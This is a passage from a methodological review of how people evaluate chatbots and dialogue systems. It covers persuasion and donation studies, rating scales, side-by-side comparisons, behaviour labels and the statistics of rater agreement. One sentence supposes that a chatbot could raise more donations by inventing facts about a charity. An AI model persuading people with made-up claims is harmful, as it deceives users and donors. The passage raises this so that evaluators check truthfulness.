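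The human evaluation didn't test whether Qwen-32B's changes of subject felt abrupt, because three graduate students compared the new system only with T5, the older language model on which it was built. On the English data, they preferred the new system's coherence in 24.4% of comparisons and T5's in 1.8%, which is good evidence of an improvement over T5.

The only direct ratings of Qwen-32B's coherence came from another language model, and they favoured it. Li, Li and Kong attribute the large models' high scores to their longer replies. That may be part of the reason, but the judge was also a Qwen model and may have been biased towards its own family. Such a bias can't be the whole explanation, though, because LLaMA-8B, from another family, scored 4.82 with similar instructions.

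The 3.80% failure rate comes from a setup in which Qwen-32B's instructions included the topic of its next reply, as predicted by a separate model. These predictions were very accurate, scoring 96.68 out of 100, so Qwen-32B mainly had to mention the topic it was given rather than find a route to the target.

The claim about forcing could still be right. Testing it would require people to talk to both systems and say, before learning the target, whether any change of subject felt abrupt. They could then say whether they accepted the suggestion, which can't be learned from replies to recorded conversations.

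### Persuasion and what people do afterwards

In some persuasion studies, researchers can observe acceptance directly. Wang, Shi and colleagues collected 1,017 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers in *Persuasion for Good* (2019). They randomly assigned one person in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. The other person knew only that the conversation would be about a charity.

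The pairs had to talk for at least ten turns. Both people then privately entered the amount they wanted to give, up to their full payment for the task. Privacy matters because people may promise money during a conversation just to avoid an awkward refusal. For 300 of the conversations, Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the person had agreed to donate and how much they had mentioned, so a promise can be compared with the actual donation.

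Afterwards, 54% of the persuaders' partners donated. Some of them would have donated anyway, so this figure doesn't measure how well the persuasion worked. Even among the persuaders, whom nobody was trying to persuade, 42% donated. To estimate the effect of persuasion, the study would have needed a group that could donate without a persuasive conversation.

Both speakers were people, so the study did not evaluate a chatbot. Its data remain useful because they include a real decision alongside each conversation. For example, *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used them to look for links between 41 persuasion strategies and donations. The charity chatbot study by Sanders and colleagues instead relied on students' questionnaire answers about donating.

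Newer experiments with AI systems include the control group that earlier ones lacked. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people discussed a real petition with an AI system, while a control group did not have that persuasive conversation. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. In the second study, people were also 6.1 points more likely to give their charity earnings to the organisation behind the petition.

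How much a model or strategy increased support for a petition was not correlated with how much it increased the number of people who signed. Asking people their opinion is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do, at least for petitions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared an AI system with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. People who talked to the AI system gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than those who talked to the canvassers. The donations were real and the comparison was demanding, but people may be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

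When the goal is to change a belief, there may be no action to observe, so researchers have to ask people what they think, and it helps to ask again later. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a language model weakened belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers. The effect lasted two months, which makes it unlikely that people were only agreeing politely.

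A conversation can change someone's belief or win a donation and still be bad. For example, a chatbot could raise more money by inventing facts about the charity, so evaluators also need to check whether its claims were true.

### Success depends on the user too

A patient user who gives clear answers and overlooks mistakes can get a booking from a system that would fail with most other users. Bodhwani and colleagues tested this on 12 versions of a shopping system, some deliberately made worse, with simulated customers who differed in cooperativeness, patience and assertiveness. Average success was 47% with the benchmark's usual customer and 27% with the more varied ones.

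Personality affected satisfaction separately from success. The systems succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical customers, but the satisfaction scores a language model gave for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

Takanobu and colleagues found large changes when real people replaced simulated users. One system's success rate fell from 40.4% to 14%, while another's barely moved, from 27.8% to 27%. The latter ranked last of the five systems with simulated users but second with real ones. The rates are not strictly comparable, because an automatic rule judged success for simulated users, while real users judged it themselves. Users in DSTC9 were too generous in judging success, so the real decline could be even larger. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) also had different winners with simulated and real users.

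Seshadri and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the same automatic check to both. So the differences they found, including the lower success rate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, can't be due to different definitions of success.

User cooperation matters just as much for other kinds of goal. A user who likes museums will accept a recommendation that others would refuse, and a regular donor needs little persuasion. When comparing systems, researchers should assign users at random and give each system the same mix of tasks. They should also report success for different groups of users, because a system can have a good average even if it works only for patient users.

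### Reporting success with length and coherence

A success rate also depends on how many turns the system is allowed. A system that usually needs 22 turns to reach the goal would fail most conversations under a 20-turn limit but might succeed in most of them if the limit were 25. Researchers could report how many conversations had succeeded after 5, 10 and 20 turns instead of choosing one limit.

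Average conversation length is also useful, but only if researchers calculate it separately for successful conversations. Otherwise, a system whose users give up after two turns will seem efficient. In DSTC9, AuGPT's conversations averaged 17.1 turns and the winner's 18.5, but AuGPT also had fewer checked successes, so its shorter conversations are not clearly an advantage. Extra turns can be worthwhile if the system uses them to confirm a date or a destination.

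For target-guided systems, coherence matters even more, because any system can get a perfect score for mentioning the target by naming it in its first reply. Suppose one system reaches 90% of its targets in two turns with an average coherence of 0.8 out of 2, and another reaches 75% in six turns with a coherence of 1.7. The first system has the higher success rate, but many users would probably rather talk to the second.

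PARADISE combined such results into one score, with weights that reflect users' satisfaction. But satisfied users may not know that their booking is wrong, and readers can't tell from a single score how much success the evaluator has traded for a smoother conversation. Reporting checked success, length and coherence separately lets readers decide how much each should count.

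## Scales, side-by-side comparisons and counted behaviours

A database can confirm a booking, but only a person can judge whether a conversation was enjoyable or pushy. Researchers have several ways of recording such judgements, and the choice can affect which system comes out ahead. Each format also has a typical error:

| Format | What the rater does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Likert rating | Scores a reply or a conversation, for example from 1 to 5 | Strict and generous raters mean different things by the same number |
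| Continuous scale | Gives any number within a wide range, often next to a reference example | The reference pulls the scores towards it |
| Pairwise comparison by turn | Chats, and picks one of two replies at every turn | Neither system has to live with its own bad replies, because the rater leaves them out |
| Pairwise comparison by dialogue | Reads two conversations and picks the better system | Obvious differences, such as length, count for too much |
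| Behaviour label | Marks whether each reply shows a defined behaviour | A trivial case and a disastrous one both count as one |

### Likert ratings depend on who gives them, and when

Raters can use the same scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of images rather than conversations, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, while another did so in 81%. These differences cancel out if every rater scores every system, but raters who take part in the conversations often hold only one or two each.

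Smith and colleagues found that their ratings depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different crowdworkers were online, so they had to evaluate all their chatbots at the same time. The order of the conversations also matters, since the first system a rater evaluates can set the standard for the next.

Ratings from ordinary users are noisier still. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) examined 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. At the end of each conversation, users rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to it again, and 44% gave a 5. An expert reread 50 of these conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. Another conversation got a 5 from the user although the chatbot twice failed to recognise the Harry Potter films, then misheard the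 user's favourite superhero film, and the user said "stop i gotta go".

Two researchers then compared about 400 pairs of Gunrock conversations, choosing the one in each pair that would make them more likely to come back. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83), but in about a third of the pairs they chose the conversation that users had rated lower. They did so 45% of the time when the ratings were one point apart, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 16% of the time when the ratings were four points apart.

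The users may have been right. They had spoken to the chatbot, and someone who loves films may enjoy even a clumsy chat about them. But a developer can't rely on a single user's rating to find the bad conversations. Liang and colleagues accept that the average of many noisy ratings can still identify the better of two chatbots.

### Continuous scales and the pull of a reference

A finer scale lets a rater record that one reply is slightly better than another when both deserve a 4 on a coarser one. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested this on single replies to 50 Reddit conversations. Four groups of 40 crowdworkers judged the readability and coherence of replies from three systems. One group used a six-point Likert scale. Another gave each reply a number from 0 to 999, with a person's reply to the same message set at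 100. A third group did the same, except that an automatic formula set the value of the person's reply. The last group ranked the replies from best to worst.

| | Likert | Number, reference of 100 | Number, calculated reference | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on readability | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on coherence | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between readability and coherence | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
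| Average time (minutes) | 33 | 42.8 | 43 | 32.5 |

Agreement here is an intraclass correlation, which compares the variation in scores between replies with the variation between raters and has a maximum of 1. The fixed reference of 100 gave the highest agreement but took 30% longer than the Likert scale.

The third row makes this result less impressive. On the Likert scale, scores for readability and coherence were almost unrelated, while on the continuous scales they rose and fell together. Raters may have decided how far a reply fell short of the person's and given roughly that number for both criteria. Santhanam and Shaikh also suspect the reference. Some of the extra agreement could then be about a general impression, and not about readability or coherence. The study can't separate the effect of the finer scale from that of the reference, because no group used a continuous scale without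 one. (Ji and colleagues also used a continuous scale, and standardised each rater's scores to remove differences in strictness.)

### ACUTE-Eval: comparing whole conversations

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) introduced a procedure for comparing whole conversations, which Smith and colleagues later adopted. Researchers first collect conversations between people and each chatbot. An outside rater then sees one conversation from each chatbot side by side, with the human users' lines in grey, and has to pick one chatbot and give a short reason. A binomial test shows whether one chatbot won more often than chance would explain.

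Each rater judges only a few pairs. In the first pair, one conversation is between two people and the other involves a weak chatbot. The researchers discard the judgements of anyone who prefers the chatbot, and of anyone who never gives a reason. This kind of check is harder with Likert ratings, because no rating is obviously correct.

Side-by-side comparison also lets a team compare a new chatbot's conversations with ones that someone else collected years ago, whereas Likert scores from two studies are generally not comparable.

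Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings of their questions. For interestingness, they measured how many raters chose the more popular of the two speakers:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| If you had to call one speaker interesting and one boring, who is more interesting? (shortened) | 86.7% |
| "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" | 81.5% |
| "Who would you rather talk to for fun?" | 70.8% |
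| "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" | 69.6% |

These figures are weak evidence for any particular wording. Each rests on about 20 judgements, so the best and worst wordings differ by three or four people's answers. All the raters judged the same hand-picked pair of conversations, in which a person was clearly better than a chatbot that kept repeating itself. A question that works well for that pair may work less well for comparing two good chatbots. Li and colleagues warn that high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters understood the question as intended. Their experiment is still a good reason to try out a question before using it in a large study.

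They then used the best wordings to compare chatbots for which earlier papers had published Likert ratings. Some of the conversations came from persona chats, as in ConvAI2, and others from Wizard of Wikipedia, where the chatbot discusses a topic in depth. The table shows how many pairs of systems differed significantly with each format:

| Question | Pairs with both results | Likert ratings | Comparisons |
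|---|---|---|---|
| More engaging (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| More interesting (personas) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| More human (personas) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| More engaging (personas) | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 17 |

Li and colleagues conclude that comparisons can be more sensitive than ratings, but the advantage, 17 to 15, is small, and the ratings did better on the last question.

Comparisons of self-chats seemed far more sensitive, with all nine pairs differing significantly on that same question. But Hugging Face's chatbot, which ranked fourth of seven when it talked to people, came last in self-chat because its conversations with itself quickly degenerated. The other six chatbots kept their order. Raters preferred Hugging Face's chatbot to a simple baseline in 55% of comparisons based on human conversations, but preferred the baseline in 74% of those based on self-chat. A large measured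 difference can therefore have little to do with how well the systems talk with users.

### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

Smith and colleagues tested whether one evaluation method is best for every pair of chatbots. They compared the full 2.7-billion-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot with three other versions: one with no minimum reply length, one with 90 million parameters, and one trained on Reddit but not on smaller collections of real dialogue. In every live chat, the crowdworker and the chatbot each sent six messages.

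In turn-by-turn comparisons, a worker chose between replies from two chatbots, and the chosen reply became part of the conversation. In single-chatbot ratings, the worker marked each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, or none of these, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. Outside raters used the ACUTE-Eval procedure to compare whole conversations, in which a chatbot talked either with a human or with itself.

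These are the full version's win rates on the question of which chatbot the workers would prefer for a long conversation. For the single-chatbot ratings, the win rate is how often the full version scored higher in repeated random samples.

| Method | No minimum length | Smaller model | Reddit training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Comparison by dialogue, human chats | 77% | 56% | 70% |
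| Comparison by dialogue, self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marks for each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating of the whole dialogue | 58% | 60% | 71% |

The method that gave the highest win rate was different for each pair. The results for humanness and interestingness followed the same pattern. Some form of dialogue comparison was best for length, dialogue ratings were best for model size, and turn comparisons were best for training.

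One reason, Smith and colleagues suggest, is that longer replies stand out when two conversations are side by side, while a worker who talks to only one chatbot may not notice their length. Another is that the Reddit version often made less sense in context, which is obvious during a conversation but easier to overlook when reading one afterwards. When outside raters compared people's chats with the two chatbots for humanness, the full version won only 54% of the time, compared with 93% when judged turn by turn.

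The researchers expected the full version to be better and treated win rates nearer 100% as a sign of sensitivity, but a higher win rate isn't always a better result. The full version's 82% against the version with shorter replies could mean that it was a better conversational partner, or only that workers like long replies. Workers who chose the longer replies often used words such as "detailed" and "information" in their reasons, while those who chose the shorter ones wrote "simple" and "direct".

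Smith and colleagues got the 93% by ignoring the first turn and counting which chatbot won more of the remaining turns in each conversation, which they did to bring out the differences. Across all single turns, the full version won 80%. That is still the highest figure for this pair, but the lead over the other methods is much smaller.

Workers took an average of 5.7 hours to compare one pair of chatbots on one question turn by turn, and 6.0 hours to compare them over whole dialogues. Rating a single chatbot took 4.4 hours and covered all three questions at once. In total, the ratings took about 18 hours and each kind of comparison took more than 50, even though the comparisons covered only three of the six possible pairs.

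When the researchers divided the results into blocks of 45 minutes' work, win rates based on the cheaper dialogue ratings varied more than those based on self-chat comparisons, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 percentage points compared with 6 to 9. This is mainly because each block contained fewer dialogue ratings than comparisons.

### The end of a conversation may count for more

Workers marked every reply and then rated the whole conversation, so Smith and colleagues could check which replies most influenced the final rating. Later replies generally predicted that rating better than earlier ones. The researchers suggest a recency effect, which psychologists have found to be strongest when people judge immediately, as these workers did.

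Workers may also have had less to judge in early messages, since these were mostly greetings. On the first turn, the full BlenderBot won only 26% of comparisons with its small version, apparently because it was less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". Either way, two chatbots with equally good replies on average could get different ratings if one happens to finish well.

### ABC-Eval: counting what the chatbot does

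A developer can't tell from a rating of 3 or a lost comparison what to fix. Finch and colleagues developed ABC-Eval, in which raters check every reply for 16 behaviours, including ignoring what the user just said, contradicting itself, getting a fact wrong, showing empathy and introducing a new topic. Each behaviour's score is the share of replies that show it. In the chatbots they tested, selected in October 2021, between 15% and 20% of replies violated common sense and about 10% ignored the user.

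The labels need clear definitions and trained raters. In a first pilot, raters had to keep four to nine labels in mind at once, and agreement was very low (alpha 0.18). With one to four labels per task, alpha rose to 0.49. Better-educated raters account for part of that increase, but agreement among graduates alone also rose, from 0.39 to 0.50. In the final procedure, raters practised on three conversations, saw explanations of their mistakes, and could continue only if they made few mistakes on the third. Too few Mechanical Turk workers passed, so the researchers hired experienced raters through the company SurgeHQ at about $20 an hour.

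The main study compared the labels with older formats on the 400 student conversations, 100 with each of the four chatbots. Outside raters gave each conversation 40 measurements, covering the 16 behaviour labels and Finch and Choi's eight criteria in each of three formats (ratings by turn, ratings by dialogue and comparisons by dialogue).

Raters agreed more closely on most of the behaviour labels than on the other measurements. The labels also better predicted the students' ratings of the overall quality of their own conversations, while comparisons predicted them worst. Ignoring the user, self-contradiction and a lack of empathy were closely related to quality, and violations of common sense were among the strongest predictors. The use of facts, whether correct or incorrect, had little relation to quality, which is a good reason not to use overall quality as a measure of accuracy.

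Finch and colleagues also tested whether each measurement added distinct information. They put all the measurements from one format into a statistical model of overall quality, then removed them one by one. Many behaviour labels and turn-level ratings did add distinct information, but the dialogue-level ratings overlapped much more, possibly because of a halo effect.

All this detail is expensive. The estimates below leave out the cost of collecting the conversations:

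| Format | Median time | Estimated cost for 400 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by dialogue, eight criteria | 2.8 minutes | $374 |
| Comparison by dialogue, eight criteria | 4.4 minutes per pair | $290 |
| Rating by turn, eight criteria | 19.9 minutes | $2,658 |
| Behaviour labels, final selection | 15.2 minutes | $2,023 |
| Behaviour labels, all 16 | 25.6 minutes | $3,414 |

### Two studies with opposite results

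Like Li and colleagues, Finch and colleagues counted how many pairs of chatbots each format could tell apart. Four chatbots make six pairs, and these are the numbers with significant differences at the 5% level:

| Criterion | Rating by turn | Rating by dialogue | Comparison by dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotional understanding | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Engagingness | 3 | 2 | 1 |
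| Grammaticality | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Informativeness | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Proactivity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Relevance | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall quality | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (of 48) | 26 | 18 | 6 |

Dialogue ratings found significant differences between more pairs of systems than comparisons did on seven of the eight criteria, the reverse of what Li and colleagues reported. The total number of significant results from comparisons is especially poor, since 48 tests at the 5% level should produce two or three by chance alone.

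Some behaviour labels separated more pairs than any of these formats did. The false-fact label separated all six, and the self-contradiction and topic-switch labels separated five each. But the topic-switch label isn't a better measure of proactivity, because it counts every new topic, whether or not it was welcome.

**Sample size** probably explains much of the conflict. Finch and colleagues had only 32 comparisons for each pair of chatbots, and cut the other formats to 32 conversations per chatbot to match. With 32 comparisons and no ties, a chatbot has to win at least 23 (72%) for the difference to be significant. When Li and colleagues asked which speaker was more engaging in persona chats with people, the most one-sided of their 28 results was 71%, so none would have been significant with 32 judgements per pair. Smith and colleagues averaged 324 dialogue comparisons for each pair and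 question, enough for a win rate of about 56% to be significant.

A comparison also records less information than two ratings do. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a comparison records only which of two ratings is higher. With 32 ratings for each chatbot, an average difference of 0.5 points is significant. At that difference, the better chatbot would win about 64% of comparisons, well below the 72% needed for significance. Comparisons can still be more sensitive than ratings if seeing both conversations makes the judgements less noisy, or if researchers collect many more of them.

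Collecting more side-by-side judgements is easy because 100 conversations from each of two chatbots make 10,000 possible pairs. But Smith and colleagues warn that the result may depend on a small set of conversations that don't represent the chatbots well. More judgements of the same conversations can't correct for that.

In the ACUTE-Eval study, participants in the conversations gave the Likert ratings and outside raters made the comparisons, so Li and colleagues changed the rater as well as the format. In the ABC-Eval study, outside raters did both tasks.

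Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, compared judgements of the ABC-Eval conversations by the students who had held them, other students, crowdworkers and three chatbot developers. The measured differences between chatbots generally varied less across these groups for ratings than for comparisons. The developers saw the largest differences. Each group made 72 to 200 comparisons but rated 177 to 400 conversations, so some of the variation in comparisons may be due to chance. Differences in raters could therefore have affected the results, but they can't explain why comparisons did so badly when the same kind of outside rater used both formats.

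The questions raters were asked are a more convincing explanation. Li and colleagues asked one broad question about each pair, such as which speaker the rater would prefer to talk to, and did not allow ties. Finch and colleagues asked about eight criteria and let raters answer "neither". On overall quality, the broadest of the eight, side-by-side comparisons and dialogue ratings each distinguished one pair of systems.

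Newer evidence also suggests that comparisons work better for broad questions. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people compared 28 language models, two at a time, in conversations of at least three turns. They called a tie in 10% of judgements of the overall winner, but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Many of the conversations may not have touched on an ethical question, leaving people nothing to compare.

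People may also judge different qualities when they see two answers together. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), a study of single responses, annotators rated responses both separately and in pairs. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the paired ratings were inconsistent with the separate ones. The study attributes this to annotators paying attention to different qualities in the two formats.

How sensitive a method seems also depends on which chatbots are compared, as the three BlenderBot pairs show. If two systems differ mainly in the length of their replies, side-by-side comparisons will seem very sensitive. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that these comparisons amplify small and often unimportant differences in tone or style, although its evidence comes from language models acting as judges.

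Sample size and the breadth of the questions seem to be the main reasons for the conflict. In a fair test, the same outside raters would judge the same conversations, answer both broad and narrow questions, and spend equal hours on each format.

### Choosing a format

Comparing whole conversations is a good way to find out whether a new version is better overall, provided there are at least a few hundred comparisons and the researchers also report reply length. Raters should talk to the systems themselves or read chats between people and the systems, and researchers should use self-chat only for early tests. *HEART* (2026) used a five-point preference scale instead of a simple choice, which lets raters show how strongly they prefer one reply.

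Petrova and colleagues sent each of the user's messages to both models, so that neither got an easier conversation. This works less well for proactive systems. If one system asks about the user's budget and the user replies "About £50", the other receives an answer to a question it didn't ask. Separate conversations are more natural for such systems, but harder to compare.

Dialogue ratings suit studies that evaluate many systems or measure how satisfied users are in absolute terms. They are cheap to collect, and Finch and colleagues recommend them for overall quality. Researchers should collect ratings for all systems over the same days and vary the order in which raters encounter the systems.

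Behaviour labels are usually worth the effort for measuring a specific fault. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors and inconsistency had little effect on people's overall scores, so a system could improve its score while getting facts wrong. Labels also show developers which replies to fix. Turn-by-turn comparisons can help locate where a conversation goes wrong, especially if one system tends to lose track of the discussion.

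Evaluating proactivity requires more than one format. Annotators can count how often the system changed the subject by labelling topic switches, but participants have to rate whether it did so too often.

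## How far raters agree, and what their disagreement means

Two people can read the same conversation and score it differently on the same question, whichever format they use. Some of this disagreement is error, but raters may also use the scale differently or want different things from a chatbot, and each cause needs a different remedy.

### Why raters disagree

Careless raters click through without reading, so their scores have little to do with the conversation. Researchers can catch many of them with attention checks and drop their ratings.

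Even careful raters disagree when their instructions are unclear or they lack information. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), annotators read exchanges with Amazon's Alexa and had to identify which parts of a session were independent of each other. Their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.16), which the study attributes to the difficulty of working out the user's goal from the turns alone. *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of in-car assistants, found high agreement on criteria that work like rules, such as the correct use of honorifics, and lower agreement on how well the assistant asked for clarification, where several replies could be partly acceptable.

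Some raters are stricter than others. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), which did not involve chatbots, agreement on whether an item contained stigma fell from 62% to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. These percentages don't show whether the newcomer was stricter or understood stigma differently.

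Raters can also have different tastes. Three people made pairwise comparisons for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, and kappa between pairs of them ranged from -0.02 to 0.23. The paper interprets this as real differences in preference, and notes that the two raters who agreed least were the most different demographically. With only three pairs of raters, that match would occur by chance one time in three.

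Raters may disagree because their tastes differ or because some of them are careless, and low agreement alone isn't enough to tell which. Researchers could ask the same people to rate some of the conversations again a week later. Careless raters would often contradict their first answers, which raters with firm tastes would rarely do.

Finally, kappa can be low because one of the categories is rare. Suppose two raters have to spot conversations that contain an insult, and each independently makes a mistake on 5% of conversations of either kind:

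| Conversations with an insult | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 0.81 |
| 2% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 0.25 |

The raters are equally accurate in both rows. But when insults are rare, most of the insults they report are false alarms, and the two raters rarely raise false alarms on the same conversation.

### A large majority with almost no agreement

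*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond when a user explains the harmless purpose behind a suspicious-looking request. A language model wrote the user's messages, so the researchers had 38 crowdworkers check whether they sounded natural. Three workers rated each of 421 messages on a four-point scale from completely natural to not at all natural.

A majority of the three workers rated 82.1% of the messages completely or mostly natural, and all three rated only 2.6% unnatural. But when the researchers reduced the scale to natural or unnatural, agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.057, Krippendorff's alpha 0.069).

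Random ratings could produce both results. Suppose each worker ignored the messages and said "natural" 73% of the time, a rate inferred from the majority figure. At least two out of three would then say "natural" for 82% of the messages, and all three would say "unnatural" for 2%. These are almost exactly the published results, so the 82.1% is no evidence that workers could tell which messages were natural. The majority vote also makes the messages look better by raising the "natural" share from about 73% of individual ratings to 82% of messages.

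Individual workers called between 11.9% and 100% of the messages they rated natural, with a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points. Each rated about 33 messages, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of only about 8 points. Most of the variation probably comes from the workers themselves. The worker at 11.9% may have been extremely strict or may have misread the scale.

The same model wrote all the messages, with the same instructions to sound casual and brief, so they may have been about equally natural. Raters can't agree on which messages are better if there is little difference between them, so the low kappa doesn't mean that the messages were bad, either.

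Zheng and colleagues conclude that the workers differed mainly in degree, because only 14.2% of the disagreements involved opposite ends of the scale. A measure that takes the size of disagreements into account would test this better, but for naturalness the researchers published chance-corrected agreement only for the two-way split. In *FIGS* (2026), raters scored conversations for sycophancy on a four-point scale. They gave the same score only a little over half the time, but were within one point of each other in 91.9% of cases. Kappa weighted by the squared difference was between 0.57 and 0.71, so those raters broadly agreed.

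### Eighteen criteria for film recommendations

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed recent study of agreement on whole conversations, *On the Reliability of User-Centric Evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems*. They took 200 dialogues from ReDial, a collection in which one person recommends films to another, so no chatbot took part. Each of the 124 people they recruited read nine of these dialogues and, as a check, one known to be poor. The raters imagined being the person looking for a film and scored 18 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers removed seven people who failed the quality checks, which left five to eight raters per dialogue.

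The analysis treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + dialogue effect + rater effect + remainder

The dialogue effect is how much better or worse than average people find this dialogue. The rater effect is how generous or strict this person is in general. The remainder covers everything else, including taste and carelessness. A statistical model estimates how much each part varies, and the reliability of one person's score is the share of the variation that comes from the dialogues:

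single-rater reliability = dialogue variance / (dialogue variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

For satisfaction this was 0.30, so 30% of the variation in scores came from general differences between the dialogues, and the other 70% came from who was rating or from chance.

### How many raters are enough

Averaging several raters' scores makes the result more reliable because their individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the single-rater reliability R:

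reliability of the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.8, k = 4 × (1 − R) / R. For satisfaction, this gives 4 × 0.70 / 0.30 = 9.3, so about 10 raters. For humanness, where R was 0.12, it gives 29.3, so about 30.

| Criterion | One rater | Average of about five raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 10 |
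| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 | 11 |
| Understanding | 0.27 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Ease of use, trust | 0.26 | 0.64 | 12 |
| Attentiveness | 0.25 | 0.63 | 12 |
| Adaptability | 0.24 | 0.62 | 13 |
| Intention to use | 0.23 | 0.60 | 14 |
| Transparency, intention to purchase, response quality, user control, novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 to 0.60 | 15 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 | 18 |
| Interaction adequacy, rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 to 0.48 | 23 |
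| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 30 |

At the rate the study paid, 10 raters for each of the 200 dialogues would cost about £840, and 30 about £2,500. A lower target would cost less. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings, used the same formula with a target of 0.75, which here would require 7 raters for satisfaction and 22 for humanness.

Müller and colleagues conclude that outside raters can judge the outcome of a conversation fairly consistently but struggle with social qualities. This is plausible, since a reader can see whether someone accepted a film but has to guess whether the two people got on. For humanness, a simpler explanation is that both speakers were always human, so there may have been little difference to detect. Raters might agree much more if the speakers included both people and chatbots.

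The formula has predicted reliability well when tested. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) had crowdworkers rate the similarity of 353 word pairs, collecting 13 ratings per pair, and then repeated the process. The reliability of a single rating was 0.574, and that of an average of 13 was 0.940. Predictions based on only two ratings per pair closely matched the measured values for averages of up to 13 ratings. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both the single-rating and average reliability, because the first describes the rating process and the second describes the averages that people use.

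The formula assumes that extra raters are like the existing ones, as *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) points out. It therefore can't predict what happens if researchers add experts to a group of crowdworkers. Experts may be worth their higher price for some criteria. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), a single expert had a reliability of 0.90 for consistency, compared with 0.83 for the average of five crowdworkers. For relevance, however, a single expert was slightly less reliable than a single crowdworker (0.45 against 0.48).

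### Why strictness probably doesn't explain the zeros

Müller and colleagues also calculated a simpler coefficient, the one-way intraclass correlation, from a model without a rater effect. For a single rater, it was 0.22 for transparency and 0.00 for each of the 17 other criteria. They attribute these low values to some raters being stricter than others, which they say obscured the differences between dialogues until the fuller model accounted for it.

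The study's own equations make this unlikely. Strictness doesn't disappear from the scores when the model has no rater effect. If researchers assign raters at random, it becomes part of the remainder:

one-way reliability = dialogue variance / (dialogue variance + remainder, including rater variance)

The fuller model also has rater variance in the denominator, so the two formulas contain the same components. If the dialogue variance is 0.30, the rater variance 0.25 and the remaining variance 0.45, both formulas give 0.30. Larger differences in strictness between raters would lower both results, so they alone can't explain why one is 0.00 and the other 0.30.

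Krippendorff's alpha for satisfaction was 0.28, close to the fuller model's 0.30. Alpha already reflects differences in strictness between raters, although Müller and colleagues argue that it is unaffected by them because it measures whether raters put the dialogues in the same order. If one rater gives three dialogues 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the order is identical, but alpha is 0 with squared distances and about -0.05 with the ordinal distances that the study used.

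*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) shows that the one-way coefficient is misleading when the same raters judge every subject and some are consistently stricter. The film study did not have the same raters for every dialogue, since each person saw only nine of the 200. Even if the same five people had rated all 200, and strictness had caused all the other variation, the coefficient for satisfaction would still have been about 0.19. Chance is not a good explanation either, because the study was large enough to detect a reliability of about 0.06.

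A calculation error seems more likely, such as software that wrongly returned zero when fitting the simpler model. This inference rests on the published equations and figures, not a reanalysis of the data. Someone could check it with the researchers' public code.

If the inference is right, the numbers of raters in the table are still valid, because they come from the fuller model. But the zeros would no longer be evidence that strictness was the main source of disagreement. The study doesn't report the rater variance separately, so it could have been large or small.

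### The halo effect

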